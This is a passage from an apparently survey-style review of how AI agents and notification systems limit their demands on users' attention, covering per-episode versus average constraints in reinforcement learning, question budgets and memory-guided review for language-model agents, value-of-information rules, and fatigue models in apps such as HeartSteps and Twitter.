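They then evaluated all the agents in the same version of the game, which counted every violation but neither punished the agent nor ended the episode. Each setting had three training runs with different random seeds and about 2,400 evaluation episodes in total. Without a shared version, an agent whose episodes ended at the first violation would have seemed to commit at most one per episode. The game's own achievement records would also have undercounted violations, because they register only the first kill of each type of creature.

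An agent with no moral rule scored 37.1 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of its No Killing episodes. Bringing violations close to zero lowered the score to between 30.9 and 31.9 with every method, a loss of about 16%. Singh and colleagues plotted average score against average violations and found, as they had expected, that all four methods lay on one frontier. Weighted sums already reach the best trade-offs between averages, so training on each episode can't improve on them by this measure.

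The methods differed in how they spread violations across episodes. The table compares three agents with similar scores in No Killing.

| Training method | Score | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility, budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

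The comparison with the weighted sum exaggerates the benefit of the per-episode limit. The weighted-sum agent killed about 1.8 times as often per step as the per-episode agent, so some of its bad episodes reflect more killing overall, not a worse spread across episodes. Singh and colleagues count the weighted sum's higher score as an advantage, but agents further up the frontier get their extra points by killing more.

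The Lagrangian agent killed at nearly the same rate as the per-episode agent, which makes that comparison fairer. The difference of about nine episodes in a thousand is statistically clear but small, partly because the Lagrangian agent had a stricter average limit of half a kill per episode. A designer who wanted at most one kill per episode would have had to know to set the limit at 0.5, whereas the per-episode utility encodes the requirement directly.

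With a budget of one kill, the per-episode agent still killed a creature in about half of its episodes (the paper gives both 48% and 56%). Larger budgets didn't raise its score. With budgets of one, two and four kills, it scored 34.2, 34.0 and 33.2, while its worst-decile average rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and then 2.10.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the running totals alone explained the result. A weighted-sum agent given the totals averaged 1.12 kills in its worst episodes and scored 32.5, while an ordinary weighted-sum agent averaged 1.18 and scored 32.9. Because the difference was small, they attribute the tighter spread to the training objective.

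In Sustainability the gap was much wider. At a score of about 34.5, the per-episode agent exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes and the Lagrangian agent in 55%, with worst-decile averages of 1.14 and 3.73 violations. This is weaker evidence, though, because an extra unit of wood was worth only about 1.1 points and taking it carried a 1-point penalty, so the per-episode agent had little reason to use its budget. One training run also collapsed. The 1.14 makes sense only as an average over very uneven runs, because an agent with at least two violations in 10% of its episodes can't have a worst-decile average below 2.

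Proportional Force was a weak test of the agents, because even the one with no moral rule hardly ever broke it. But it did reveal a danger in learning the utility from examples. Singh and colleagues had also trained a small network to imitate their rule, using episodes from other agents. None of those episodes had more than one violation of Proportional Force, and at high scores the network rated three violations as better than one. A designer who uses logs to learn how harmful interruptions are could get a similar error if the logs came from a system that never interrupted users badly.

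These results come from one game, with three training runs per setting. The step-by-step rewards add up exactly to an episode's utility only without discounting. Singh and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 and found that this shifted scores by up to three or four points, as much as the entire score lost by keeping to a one-kill budget.

### When the worst episodes stay bad

In No Killing, the per-episode agent lost no more score than the Lagrangian agent did, but Tetteh and Fleming found tasks in which no method they tried could protect the worst episodes without losing too much return. They began with simulated robots that have to reach targets while avoiding hazards, with a limit of 25 units of cost per episode. With five standard algorithms, the average cost in the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. On the easiest task, one algorithm kept its average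 cost across all episodes to 19, but its worst 10% averaged 139. It had also nearly stopped reaching targets, and its return was 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best algorithms.

They then tried four kinds of stricter constraint in 38 training runs. In one, the robot could observe how much of its cost budget remained. Another set the penalty from the worst results in the ten most recent episodes, so that rare bad episodes would raise it. As the constraints tightened, the return fell towards zero, but the worst episodes remained far over the limit.

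The results were very different for simulated robots that must run without breaking a speed limit. Several methods kept the worst episodes within the limit without losing much return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that success depends on how often an episode can be both safe and productive. In one running task, all the episodes they checked were within the limit and had high returns. In a task where the robot has to press buttons among hazards, only 7% of episodes were within the limit. They warn that the methods succeeded only on running tasks and failed only on navigation tasks, so some other difference between the tasks might explain the results.

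If they are right, a strict limit per session should barely reduce the agent's task performance with users who take frequent breaks, because the agent can do most of its work during those breaks. An emergency dispatcher on a busy shift may have no good moment for an interruption. The agent could still keep to its limit by staying silent, but it would collect almost no answers.

### Which attention costs can be averaged

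The Craftax study involved cows and trees rather than human users, so it doesn't show how people experience interruptions. Its detector also counted nearly every violation, while a prompting system can only guess which of its prompts did harm. But the question of whether a good episode makes up for a bad one applies to both. Singh and colleagues argue that good episodes don't make up for ethical harms, since a creature killed in one episode stays dead however well the agent behaves in the next. They accept averages for things like power or bandwidth, where using less in one episode offsets using more in another.

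Some demands on attention add up the way bandwidth use does. If each prompt takes ten seconds to read and the same person reads all of them, thirty prompts take five minutes of that person's time, whether they come evenly over a month or mostly in one week. An average limit is then enough, and the Lagrangian method is simpler to use.

Other harms are more like the harm to the creatures. Keeping the phone quiet the next day doesn't make up for breaking someone's train of thought during an exam or a presentation, or for a bad session that makes the user uninstall the app. In these cases harm rises sharply past some threshold, so a designer should judge each session separately.

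Averages are also hard to defend when the sessions belong to different people. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* recommends the per-episode criterion for this case. Suppose a survey agent may send an average of one mid-task prompt per user. It could meet this limit by sending ten prompts to each of the 10% of users who answer most readily and none to anyone else.

A per-session limit can still miss harm on other timescales. If an app may interrupt once per session, a user who opens it twenty times a day could be interrupted twenty times. Mertens and colleagues simulated an employer who assigns three workers to three toxic jobs over a month. A schedule trained on monthly totals rotated the workers and kept each of them close to the monthly limit, but sometimes exceeded the daily one. Training on daily doses alone kept the workers in the same jobs, regardless of how much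 exposure accumulated. When the researchers combined daily, monthly and long-run criteria, the program gave the least experienced worker the most dangerous job and protected the other two. The objective added up the workers' utilities, so greater safety for some could offset harm to another. This is a toy problem, but a team that adds up its users' burdens would allow the same trade-off.

If the limit is on the number of questions, training isn't needed to enforce it, because the system can stop asking when it reaches the limit, as with the interruption budgets that Zhang and colleagues use. Training matters when the limit is on something that depends on the user's situation or reaction, which the system often learns only after it has spoken.

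Average limits are particularly risky in mental health support. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2025) proposes Responsible Reinforcement Learning, a method for choosing supportive messages for people with conditions such as depression or addiction. The state includes an estimate of the user's emotions, drawn from sources such as their writing, tone of voice or self-reports. The reward combines platform engagement with how well the message suits the user's mood, minus a penalty for unsafe actions. The Lagrangian method enforces a separate limit on the expected cost of inappropriate or unsafe messages.

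Keerthana and Gupta say this guarantees that emotionally unsafe actions stay below a set level of risk. But the limit applies to the average, so a system could satisfy it by treating most people well and repeatedly distressing a few. They outline a simulation with artificial users but report no results, so there is no evidence yet of how the method behaves. Their proposed measure of engagement also needs to change before anyone runs the simulation. It counts how often the system chooses to engage the user, so a system that sent a message at every step would get a perfect score even if nobody replied.

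## Question budgets for language-model agents

Software can enforce an interruption budget without retraining the agent, so budgets also work with commercial language models that a company can use but not modify. Zhang and colleagues tested budgets on eight models and measured how demanding each question was.

### How software enforces the budget

The agents in this study served customers of a shop, an airline and a telecoms company, and bought products from an online store on people's behalf. Another language model played the customer, who opened with a vague request and gave details only when the agent asked.

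Before a message reaches the customer, a classifier decides whether it counts against the budget. Any request for information, approval or a choice counts, except required identity checks and confirmations. A message that mixes a required request with an optional one also counts. On 100 test cases, the classifier agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

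The agent's instructions state the budget. If the agent has used up the budget and tries to ask another optional question, the software withholds the question from the customer and tells the agent to continue with the information it has. If the agent keeps trying, the software replies in the customer's place: "I'm sorry, I don't have time to answer more questions."

The budget counts messages, so an agent can put several questions into one. The share of optional messages with more than one question was 53% without a limit and 64% with a limit of one message. The limit still reduced the average number of separate questions per session from 5.4 to 1.7.

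### What each question costs the user

The penalties that Zhang and colleagues give each optional message add up to its user-attention cost:

cost = 1 + (1 − readability / 20) + (1 − value / 10)

The minimum charge for a message is 1. The first bracket is the reading-effort charge, based on a readability score from 0 to 20. The second is the avoidability charge, based on a score from 0 to 10 for how much the agent needs the answer. A question gets a high need score only if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task depends on it, and the user can supply it. A language model assigns both scores, the second without access to the user's reply.

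Suppose an agent asks, "Would you like the refund on your card or as store credit?" This question has a readability of 15 and a value of 9, so it uses 1 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 1.35 of the agent's question budget. Another agent asks the customer to "verify the fulfilment parameters" of an order that it could look up itself. That question has a readability of 8 and a value of 2, so it uses 1 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.4, about 1.8 times as much as the refund question.

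To check the formula against human judgement, two professional annotators read 120 pairs of conversations. In 60 of the pairs, both conversations had the same number of optional messages. When the annotators found one conversation in these 60 pairs more tiring than the other, its value under the formula was also higher 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The study was small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 85%. It also included only equal-count pairs whose costs differed by at least 0.5, which makes agreement easier. Most of the agreement came from the avoidability charge, which by itself identified the more tiring conversation 74% of the time. The reading-effort charge did so only 57% of the time, but the conversations differed little in readability, so this was a weak test of it. The annotators were reading other people's conversations, which may feel different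 from answering the questions themselves.

### What one, two or three questions buy

The table shows averages for the eight models across the four kinds of customer service. Task reward runs from 0 to 100. Some figures are derived from the differences and percentages that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Optional messages allowed | Task reward | Attention cost | Share of unlimited reward | Share of the gain from asking |
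|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 0 | 72% | 0% |
| 1 | 42.3 | 1.19 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 45.4 | 2.13 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 46.6 | 2.84 | 94% | 80% |
| No limit | 49.4 | 4.42 | 100% | 100% |

Budgets of one, two and three messages reduce the demand on the user's attention by 73%, 52% and 36%, while keeping 86% to 94% of the reward earned by asking freely. But these shares of total reward understate the loss from limiting questions, because an agent that can't ask anything already earns 72%. Asking freely adds 14 points of reward, and an agent limited to one message loses about half of that gain.

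The loss varied with the task. In the online store, an agent limited to one message kept 93% of the gain from asking, because a shopper can give a size, a colour and a price limit in a single reply. In the other three domains, such an agent kept only 20% to 35%.

A budget of three questions raised the attention cost in the online store by 10%. The limit can only remove questions, so the increase must come from the instructions, which told agents that they could ask up to three. Llama-4-Maverick, which had asked almost no questions, began to ask more, and its reward also rose. A company could avoid this effect by enforcing a budget without telling the agent, but the agent then couldn't plan which questions to use it on.

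The savings also depend on leaving required exchanges out of the total, and there were more than three per session. A customer who has just answered two security questions may not care that the company's rules required them. If each required exchange counts as 1, the three budgets save 38%, 27% and 17%.

### The price at which a budget pays off

Whether a budget is worth its loss in reward depends on how much users value their attention. Going from no limit to a budget of three saves 4.42 − 2.84 = 1.58 units of attention and loses 2.8 points of reward, which is 2.8 / 1.58, or about 1.8 points per unit. The budget therefore benefits only users who would give up more than about 1.8 points of reward to save one unit of attention.

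One point is roughly a one-percentage-point chance of success, so if success is worth $50 to a customer, 1.8 points are worth 90 cents. A perfectly clear and necessary question counts as one unit. At that value of success, the budget suits customers who would pay more than 90 cents to avoid such a question.

The same calculation can compare the budgets. On the averages in the table, a budget of two is best when the penalty per question is between about 1.8 and 3.3 points, a budget of one is best between 3.3 and 5.8, and a ban on optional questions is best above 5.8. A budget of three comes close but is never the best. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure what penalty real customers would assign to a question.

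The averages also combine models that ask very differently. In telecoms support, GPT-4.1 sent 5.7 optional messages per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra sent 1.6 and gained 31.9. With a penalty of 3 points per unit, the best budget was three messages for GPT-6-Astra, two for Grok-4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, and one for the other five models. A single budget for every model would stop the best askers too early or let the worst ones continue too long.

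### Why telling agents to ask less did little

A simpler approach is to tell the agent to ask fewer questions. Zhang and colleagues told agents that every question takes the user's time and attention, and that they should ask only when they couldn't otherwise proceed. This instruction reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16% and lowered the reward by 2.4 points. The budget of three questions lowered the reward by a similar amount, 2.8 points, but reduced the demand on attention by more than twice as much.

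The notice left each model to judge whether it could proceed without asking. Averaged over the four domains, GPT-6-Astra's attention cost fell by about 30%, while Llama-4-Maverick's rose slightly. A budget limits the number of messages regardless of the model's judgement, but the model must still choose good questions.

### Reviewing each question against memory

To improve that choice, Zhang and colleagues added a step called memory-guided review. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes, and the agent drafts a question about the size.

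1. The classifier checks whether the question is optional. Required questions go straight to the customer.
2. If the question is optional and some of the budget remains, the software calls the same language model again as a reviewer. The reviewer sees the draft, the remaining budget, recent evidence and a memory of the session.
3. The memory holds the customer's initial request and every reply word for word, which the model can't edit. It also holds a summary that the model can revise, with links to the evidence for each entry.
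4. The reviewer approves the question, replaces it with a better one, or blocks it because the answer is in memory or the agent can look it up.
5. A question that reaches the customer uses one unit of the budget. A blocked question uses none, and the agent carries on without asking.

The memory stores the customer's words separately from what the agent finds with its tools. If the agent finds a larger size in stock, that doesn't mean the customer wants it.

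With the same budgets, review reduced the attention cost by a further 13% and lowered the reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less, but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more. Review added an average of 1.8 model calls and about eight seconds per session.

Reviewing the agent's questions helped only when the reviewer had memory. Without it, the reviewer removed good and bad questions alike, and the agent earned less reward than an unreviewed agent with the same attention cost. In telecoms support, 36% of GPT-6-Astra's questions about the customer's phone line were repeats when the reviewer had no memory. Letting the reviewer read more of the recent conversation halved that share, and letting it keep the customer's replies reduced it to 1%.

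Training can also reduce avoidable questions. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to look up missing information itself. The agent more than doubled its success on retail tasks while asking customers fewer questions.

### Questions the agent should have asked

A score based on the questions an agent asks doesn't measure the ones it fails to ask. In the online store, each shopper had about seven unstated requirements, and agents with no limit on questions discovered only 31% of them. Agents with a question budget discovered 28%, and review reduced this to 23%. Part of the drop came from asking fewer questions, but when Zhang and colleagues compared agents that asked equally often, those with review still discovered fewer requirements.

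The reviewer treated the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences. For example, it could block a question about which waist size the shopper wanted because the page listed the available sizes. About 95% of the questions it blocked concerned requirements the shopper had, compared with 94% of those it approved, so the reviewer barely separated needed questions from needless ones.

Zhang and colleagues then required the reviewer to justify each block by citing an earlier answer, naming a tool that would return the answer, or explaining why no answer could change what the agent did. On three models, the share of drafts it blocked fell from 29% to 10%, and the reward rose from 40.0 to 45.2. But the rule seemed to lower the reward in retail support during development, so they used it only in the online store. The reviewer needs different instructions for different tasks, and a company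 would have to test for missed questions to find out which instructions work.

The effect of review also depended on how readily customers volunteered information. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Astra and a question budget of one, review raised the reward by 11.7 points when simulated customers revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmark's original instructions. Budgets saved attention with both kinds of customer.

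### When the user holds the clues

Budgets worked less well on a research task. An agent had to identify something from a collection of documents, starting from two weak clues. The simulated user remembered 2 to 20 more clues and usually gave one per question. Zhang and colleagues tested five models with budgets of one to eight questions.

On average, budgets reduced the demand on users' attention by 16% and lowered the reward from 32.7 to 29.6. Budgets broke even when a unit of attention was worth about 7 points, nearly four times the value for a budget of three in customer service. At 3 points per unit, users were better off with no limit. Adding memory-guided review reduced the demand by another 5% but lowered the reward by another 0.9 points, so users were still better off with no limit.

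Without a limit, agents had asked at most about two questions per task. Few of these were unnecessary, and removing one could mean missing a clue. The notice to ask sparingly worked better here than the budgets, reducing demands on the user's attention by 17% while lowering reward by 1 point. A fixed limit is most useful when agents ask many unnecessary questions.

### Asking only when the answer is worth it

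Instead of fixing the number of questions, an agent can estimate what each answer would be worth. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a rule with two parts:

value of a question = expected utility of acting after the answer − expected utility of acting now

ask if the value of the question is greater than its cost

Like Horvitz's rule, this method weighs expected benefit against the burden on the user, but the agent estimates each question's benefit from the answers it might get.

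Suppose an agent is 70% sure that a user wants a morning flight and 30% sure that they want an evening one. The right booking has a utility of 1 and the wrong one 0. If the agent books a morning flight now, its expected utility is 0.7. If it asks first, it will book the right flight, for a utility of 1. Asking therefore adds 0.3, so if interrupting the user lowers utility by 0.05, the agent should ask. If it were 97% sure, asking would add only 0.03, and it should book without asking. But if the right booking had a utility of 10, asking would add 0.3 even at 97%, and the agent should ask. A question that couldn't change the booking adds nothing, however unsure the agent is about the answer.

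The method uses a language model to list what the user might want, assign a probability to each possibility, predict how each kind of user would answer a question, and revise the probabilities after each imagined answer. Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. In 18 of 20 conditions, it matched or beat the best rival methods, including asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model was confident enough.

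The table gives one model's average scores on a mixture of animal guessing and medical diagnosis, after subtracting the penalty for asking questions. The competing methods had an advantage because the researchers tried nine settings for them and kept the best.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
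| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The rule did worst when the penalty for asking questions was highest. At a penalty of 0.20, the best policy was to ask nothing, but the agent following the rule still asked enough questions to bring its score below zero. With accurate probabilities, the rule would on average do at least as well as acting immediately, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. An agent with this fault interrupts its users too much when their attention is most valuable.

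The rule also applies the same penalty to every question, no matter how many the agent has already asked or how confusing the question is. Dong and colleagues describe this as a simplification and note that a designer could substitute a different penalty.

In customer service, Zhang and colleagues' own version of the method raised the attention cost by 4% and lowered the reward by 2 points. When they combined it with a budget on three models, the resulting agent asked as often as an agent with only the budget, but it chose less valuable questions and earned 4.6 fewer points at the same attention cost.

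However, their version measured how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty, not how much it would improve the result. In the flight example, it could approve a question about the user's reason for travelling even if the answer would not affect the booking. Its estimates did not correlate with the value scores of the questions it approved. The test is therefore evidence against asking just to reduce uncertainty, and weaker evidence about the original rule.

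A newer version that estimates the effect on the task did much better. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested it on planning household tasks to suit a user's preferences in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. It satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 points higher than an agent that always asked. The users were again simulated, and no test has yet compared this version with memory-guided review on the same tasks.

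Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also have the agent compare asking first with acting and being corrected by the user. Suppose the penalty for burdening the user is 0.05 for a question and 0.1 for a correction. An agent that is 70% sure will need a correction 30% of the time, for an expected penalty of 0.03, so it should act. If the penalty for a correction is 0.3, the expected penalty for acting is 0.09, and it should ask. In their question-answering test, asking first often had no advantage. This reasoning works only if users notice mistakes and can undo them, and some of the robot waiter's customers didn't notice its mistakes.

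### When to spend a question

A budget limits how many questions an agent asks but not when it asks them. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They removed a piece of information from the instructions for long tasks, then supplied it at different points while the agent worked. The table shows, for one set of tasks, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means the agent didn't know exactly what to produce, and "input" means it didn't know which data to use.

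| When the agent got the information | Goal | Input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal early nearly doubled the chance of success, but most of that benefit was gone 30% of the way through the task. An agent that has spent 30 steps building a report for calendar quarters gains little from learning that the user meant fiscal quarters. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway. On these figures, though, it adds only 0.03 to the chance of success by then, compared with 0.13 near the start.

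In a separate test, three models from late 2025 were allowed to ask the user questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If an agent can ask only one question and waits until it is stuck, it may interrupt the user for an answer that comes too late to help. An early question is probably also easier on the user, who has just written the request and may not yet have started something else.

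### Remembering how a user wants to be asked

The memory in memory-guided review lasts for one session. People who use an assistant for months may also expect it to learn when they want it to ask, confirm or just act. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can learn this.

The researchers built four simulated users from characters in the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, and changed the names so that models couldn't rely on knowing the shows. Each user had 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as whether it should contact them unprompted or handle one task at a time. A preference could differ between work and personal life, and five settings per user changed during the simulation. The users revealed their settings only by reacting to what the agent did. After 99 sessions over four simulated months, the researchers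 checked whether the agent chose the right setting in new situations.

Random choices would have been right 45.2% of the time, and agents with no memory were right 49.6% of the time. Three systems that store past conversations and retrieve relevant parts scored about 50%, so they had learned almost nothing from months of feedback. Only an agent that kept its notes in a single file and read the whole file every time did clearly better, at 59.2%.

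The retrieval systems often had the information but failed to find it. In one case, a user had objected to a reminder that the agent sent unprompted. When the agent was later deciding whether to contact the same user, one system retrieved the old reminder but not the objection. In a sample of 334 decisions with these systems, the retrieved text contained a relevant preference only seven times. With the file, a relevant preference was present in 60 of 111 decisions.

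With the file, however, the agent applied preferences too widely. When a user wanted different treatment at work and at home, the agent with the file got both right in 14% of cases, compared with 22% for an agent with no memory. If questions irritate a user at work, an assistant might learn not to ask them and then send a message to the user's family without checking.

When Li and colleagues told agents each preference directly, the agents nearly always selected the right setting but often reverted to their usual behaviour. One agent chose to hide its reasoning, then added three reasons under the heading "Why that day". When users wanted agents to gather information in several rounds or in a structured way, the agents mostly asked too little and guessed the rest.

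Software can store and enforce separate question limits for work and home, so a user who wants fewer questions doesn't have to rely on the agent to remember that preference. But a limit can't help a user who wants the agent to ask more.

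## Fatigue that builds up: notifications and health prompts

A question budget resets with each task, but the user's irritation may carry over. Someone who welcomes the first reminder to take a walk may swipe away the fortieth without reading it. In *Quick Question*, the share of the learning agent's prompts that people answered fell from 42% to 20% over five weeks.

Many notification systems can't learn to prevent such a decline because they score each prompt separately. They usually use a contextual bandit, which *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes as a one-step Markov decision process. In a bandit, an action affects the immediate reward but not the user's next state. For example, a bandit that sends walking reminders compares how far people walk with and without one. If the fortieth reminder works half as well as the first, the bandit lowers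 its estimate for the fortieth but doesn't attribute the drop to the 39 earlier reminders that wore the user out.

### How a longer horizon changes the decision

In an invented example, an app can send one question a day. A rested user answers half the time and a tired user 20% of the time. Every question leaves the user tired the next day, and one day without a question restores them. A bandit sends a question every day, because a 20% chance of an answer is better than none. Over 30 days it averages 0.5 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.3 answers. An agent that sends a question every other day averages 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 answers from half as many questions.

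The discount factor γ determines which schedule the agent learns. With a tired user, asking every day from now on is worth 0.2 / (1 − γ). Staying quiet today and then asking every other day, starting tomorrow, is worth 0.5γ / (1 − γ²). The second value is higher when γ is above 2/3, so the agent will then learn to wait, provided its state shows whether the user is tired.

Planning over a longer horizon protects users only when their fatigue loses the system more answers than the extra prompts bring in. If tired users answered 30% of the time instead of 20%, asking every day would bring in 9.2 answers over 30 days, and the agent would ask daily whatever its discount factor, even though its users could be just as tired of the prompts.

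### HeartSteps: a running total of recent prompts

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk more. At five times of day chosen by the user, it decides whether to send an activity suggestion suited to the user's current situation. In its first trial, 37 sedentary adults used the app for 42 days, with a 30% chance of receiving a suggestion each time. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) reports that the suggestions had less effect as the study went on, and less effect on people who had recently received many of them.

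For the second version, they designed an algorithm that learns separately for each person. Its reward is the logarithm of the user's step count in the 30 minutes after each decision. It represents fatigue with a "dosage" variable, *X*, which starts at 0 and changes at every decision time:

Xₜ₊₁ = λXₜ + 1{Eₜ₊₁}

The last term is 1 if the app has sent a walking suggestion or a reminder to stop sitting since the previous decision time, and 0 otherwise. Liao and colleagues set λ to 0.95 after analysing the first trial. With that value, a single suggestion adds 1 to the dosage, and its contribution falls to 0.77 after a day and 0.17 after a week. If someone gets a suggestion at every opportunity, their dosage approaches 20.

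The dosage does not depend on how the user reacted, so a welcome suggestion at lunch raises it as much as one that interrupts a meeting.

Each night, the algorithm estimates how much an extra suggestion would reduce later rewards. With at most five noisy step counts a day, it can't learn everything that a suggestion changes. Liao and colleagues therefore use a simplified Markov decision process in which suggestions affect the future only through the dosage. For each dosage *x*, the algorithm calculates the best discounted total of future rewards if it sends a suggestion now, H(x, 1), and if it doesn't, H(x, 0). The future cost of sending is

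η(x) = γH(x, 0) − γH(x, 1)

The algorithm then estimates the chance that the suggestion's immediate benefit exceeds η(x), and sends the suggestion with that probability. If η were always 0, it would be a bandit algorithm. The table uses invented figures for a suggestion with an estimated benefit of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Future cost η | Chance that the benefit exceeds the cost | Probability of sending |
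|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 7% | 20% |

The last two columns differ because the researchers keep the probability of sending between 20% and 80%. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives these limits for a trial with 91 users, while the 2019 design had a lower limit of 10%. The randomness lets the algorithm keep learning and helps researchers analyse the data afterwards. But the lower limit also imposes a minimum burden, because at 20% a user who is always available gets an average of one walking suggestion a day, even if the algorithm has strong evidence that suggestions don't help them.

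Liao and colleagues chose the discount factor by simulation. They tried values from 0 to 0.95, and 0.9 gave the highest reward in all three rounds. At 0.9, a loss of steps a week from now counts 2.5% as much as a loss today, so fatigue that takes weeks to develop has little effect on the algorithm's decisions. A higher discount factor would give slow fatigue more weight, but it would also make the estimates noisier and learning slower.

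### HeartSteps with real users

In simulations based on the first trial, the algorithm earned more total reward than a bandit for 29 of 37 simulated users. This comparison favours the new algorithm, because the simulated users tired as the dosage formula assumes. The algorithm also better separated the effect of a suggestion from the user's ordinary walking, so some of the gain may not come from accounting for future fatigue.

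Liao and colleagues then reported on a pilot with eight people. On average, participants took 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision time than in a first week without suggestions, and seven of the eight improved. But the pilot had no control group, and the app offered other help, such as weekly planning, so the suggestions may not explain the increase.

Two participants received more suggestions than they should have. One didn't respond, and the algorithm's estimate of the suggestions' benefit fell below zero, yet the probability of sending one stayed between 20% and 40%. The other responded strongly at first, but less so from about 10 July, after many suggestions. The probability of sending didn't really start to fall until 16 July, about 30 decisions later. Liao and colleagues concluded that the estimate of a suggestion's later negative effects must adjust faster, and that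 the app should send fewer suggestions when there is little evidence that they work.

*Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* sets out the protocol for a year-long HeartSteps trial that randomizes every suggestion. Researchers can use the trial to estimate the effect of a suggestion at a given moment, but not to find out whether people walk more with HeartSteps than without it, because every participant gets the app.

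It is also hard to tell whether the algorithm has learned anything about a particular user. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues warn that an algorithm that acts partly at random can seem to have adapted to someone by chance. To check, they rerun the algorithm 500 times on a simulated version of the user for whom suggestions make no difference. If equally striking patterns often appear in these reruns, the original pattern is weak evidence of learning.

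Missing data can also lead to badly chosen prompts. Oralytics, an app connected to an electric toothbrush, decides twice a day whether to send a prompt about brushing, based partly on the person's recent brushing and engagement. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, report that brushing data sometimes arrived late or never, because of badly docked toothbrushes or connection problems. An algorithm that treated missing data as missed brushing would pester people who had just brushed. In one HeartSteps trial, the algorithm used substitute values when step counts were late. The real counts later overwrote the substitutes, so researchers could not reconstruct some decisions.

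### Fatigue that leaves the task reward intact

The HeartSteps algorithm accounts for fatigue only if it reduces walking. *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change* shows what this can miss by simulating users whose utility combines progress towards a step goal with the quadratic notification penalty, weighted by how much each user cares about the two. It compares, on 20 simulated users, a policy that always sends a notification with one that sends a notification only when the user's step count is below their goal.

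Constant notifications produced more steps but a lower weighted utility. All 20 users belonged to an "active" group that cared more about steps, and less about notifications, than the other group in the simulation. The researchers built this conflict into the simulation, because a quadratic penalty eventually outweighs a steady gain in steps. But the example shows why a longer horizon isn't enough. Constant notifications kept step counts high throughout, so an agent rewarded only for steps would choose them no matter how far ahead it planned.

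The same researchers asked 209 people in the United States how well five kinds of encouragement would motivate them to exercise. On average, people rated notifications lowest and financial incentives highest, but individual ratings varied widely. In a second simulation, which combined these ratings with gym attendance records, an algorithm that considered individual preferences satisfied them much better than one that aimed to maximize gym visits, and produced a similar number of visits. However, choosing at random also produced about as many visits, so respecting preferences could not have reduced visits by much in this test.

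### Twitter's model of a losing streak

Technology companies can test notification policies on far more people than a health trial can recruit. In *Should I send this notification?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a system they tested at Twitter. They point out that a system maximizing immediate opens, like the bandit above, will always send a notification.

The alternative from O'Brien and colleagues tracks each user's streak of opened or ignored notifications. Three opened in a row give a streak of 3, and three ignored give −3. A single ignored notification turns a streak of 3 into −1. For each of six types of user, they used past records to estimate how much each streak raised or lowered people's chance of opening the next notification, compared with their usual rate. After a run of ignored notifications, people opened the next one less often than usual.

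That correlation doesn't prove that ignoring notifications makes people ignore more of them, because someone who opens notifications only at weekends would produce the same pattern. O'Brien and colleagues therefore multiplied the effect by κ, the fraction they assumed to be causal. If people open 30% fewer notifications than usual after a run of ignored ones, and κ is 0.2, they attribute a 6% drop to the run itself. The system then calculates how likely a person must be to open a notification for sending it to increase the discounted total of present and future opens.

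HeartSteps's dosage falls when the app sends nothing, but a Twitter streak doesn't change until the next notification. A user with a streak of −5 still has a streak of −5 after a month without notifications. The model therefore assigns no benefit to giving a tired user a rest, and the only way to end a negative streak is to send a notification the user opens.

O'Brien and colleagues tested several versions on Twitter users for 33 days. The table compares them with Twitter's existing rule, which sent a notification if the predicted chance that the user would open it was above a threshold. Some versions also had a higher daily limit on notifications.

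| Policy | Change in daily limit | Notifications sent | Open rate | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 0 | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
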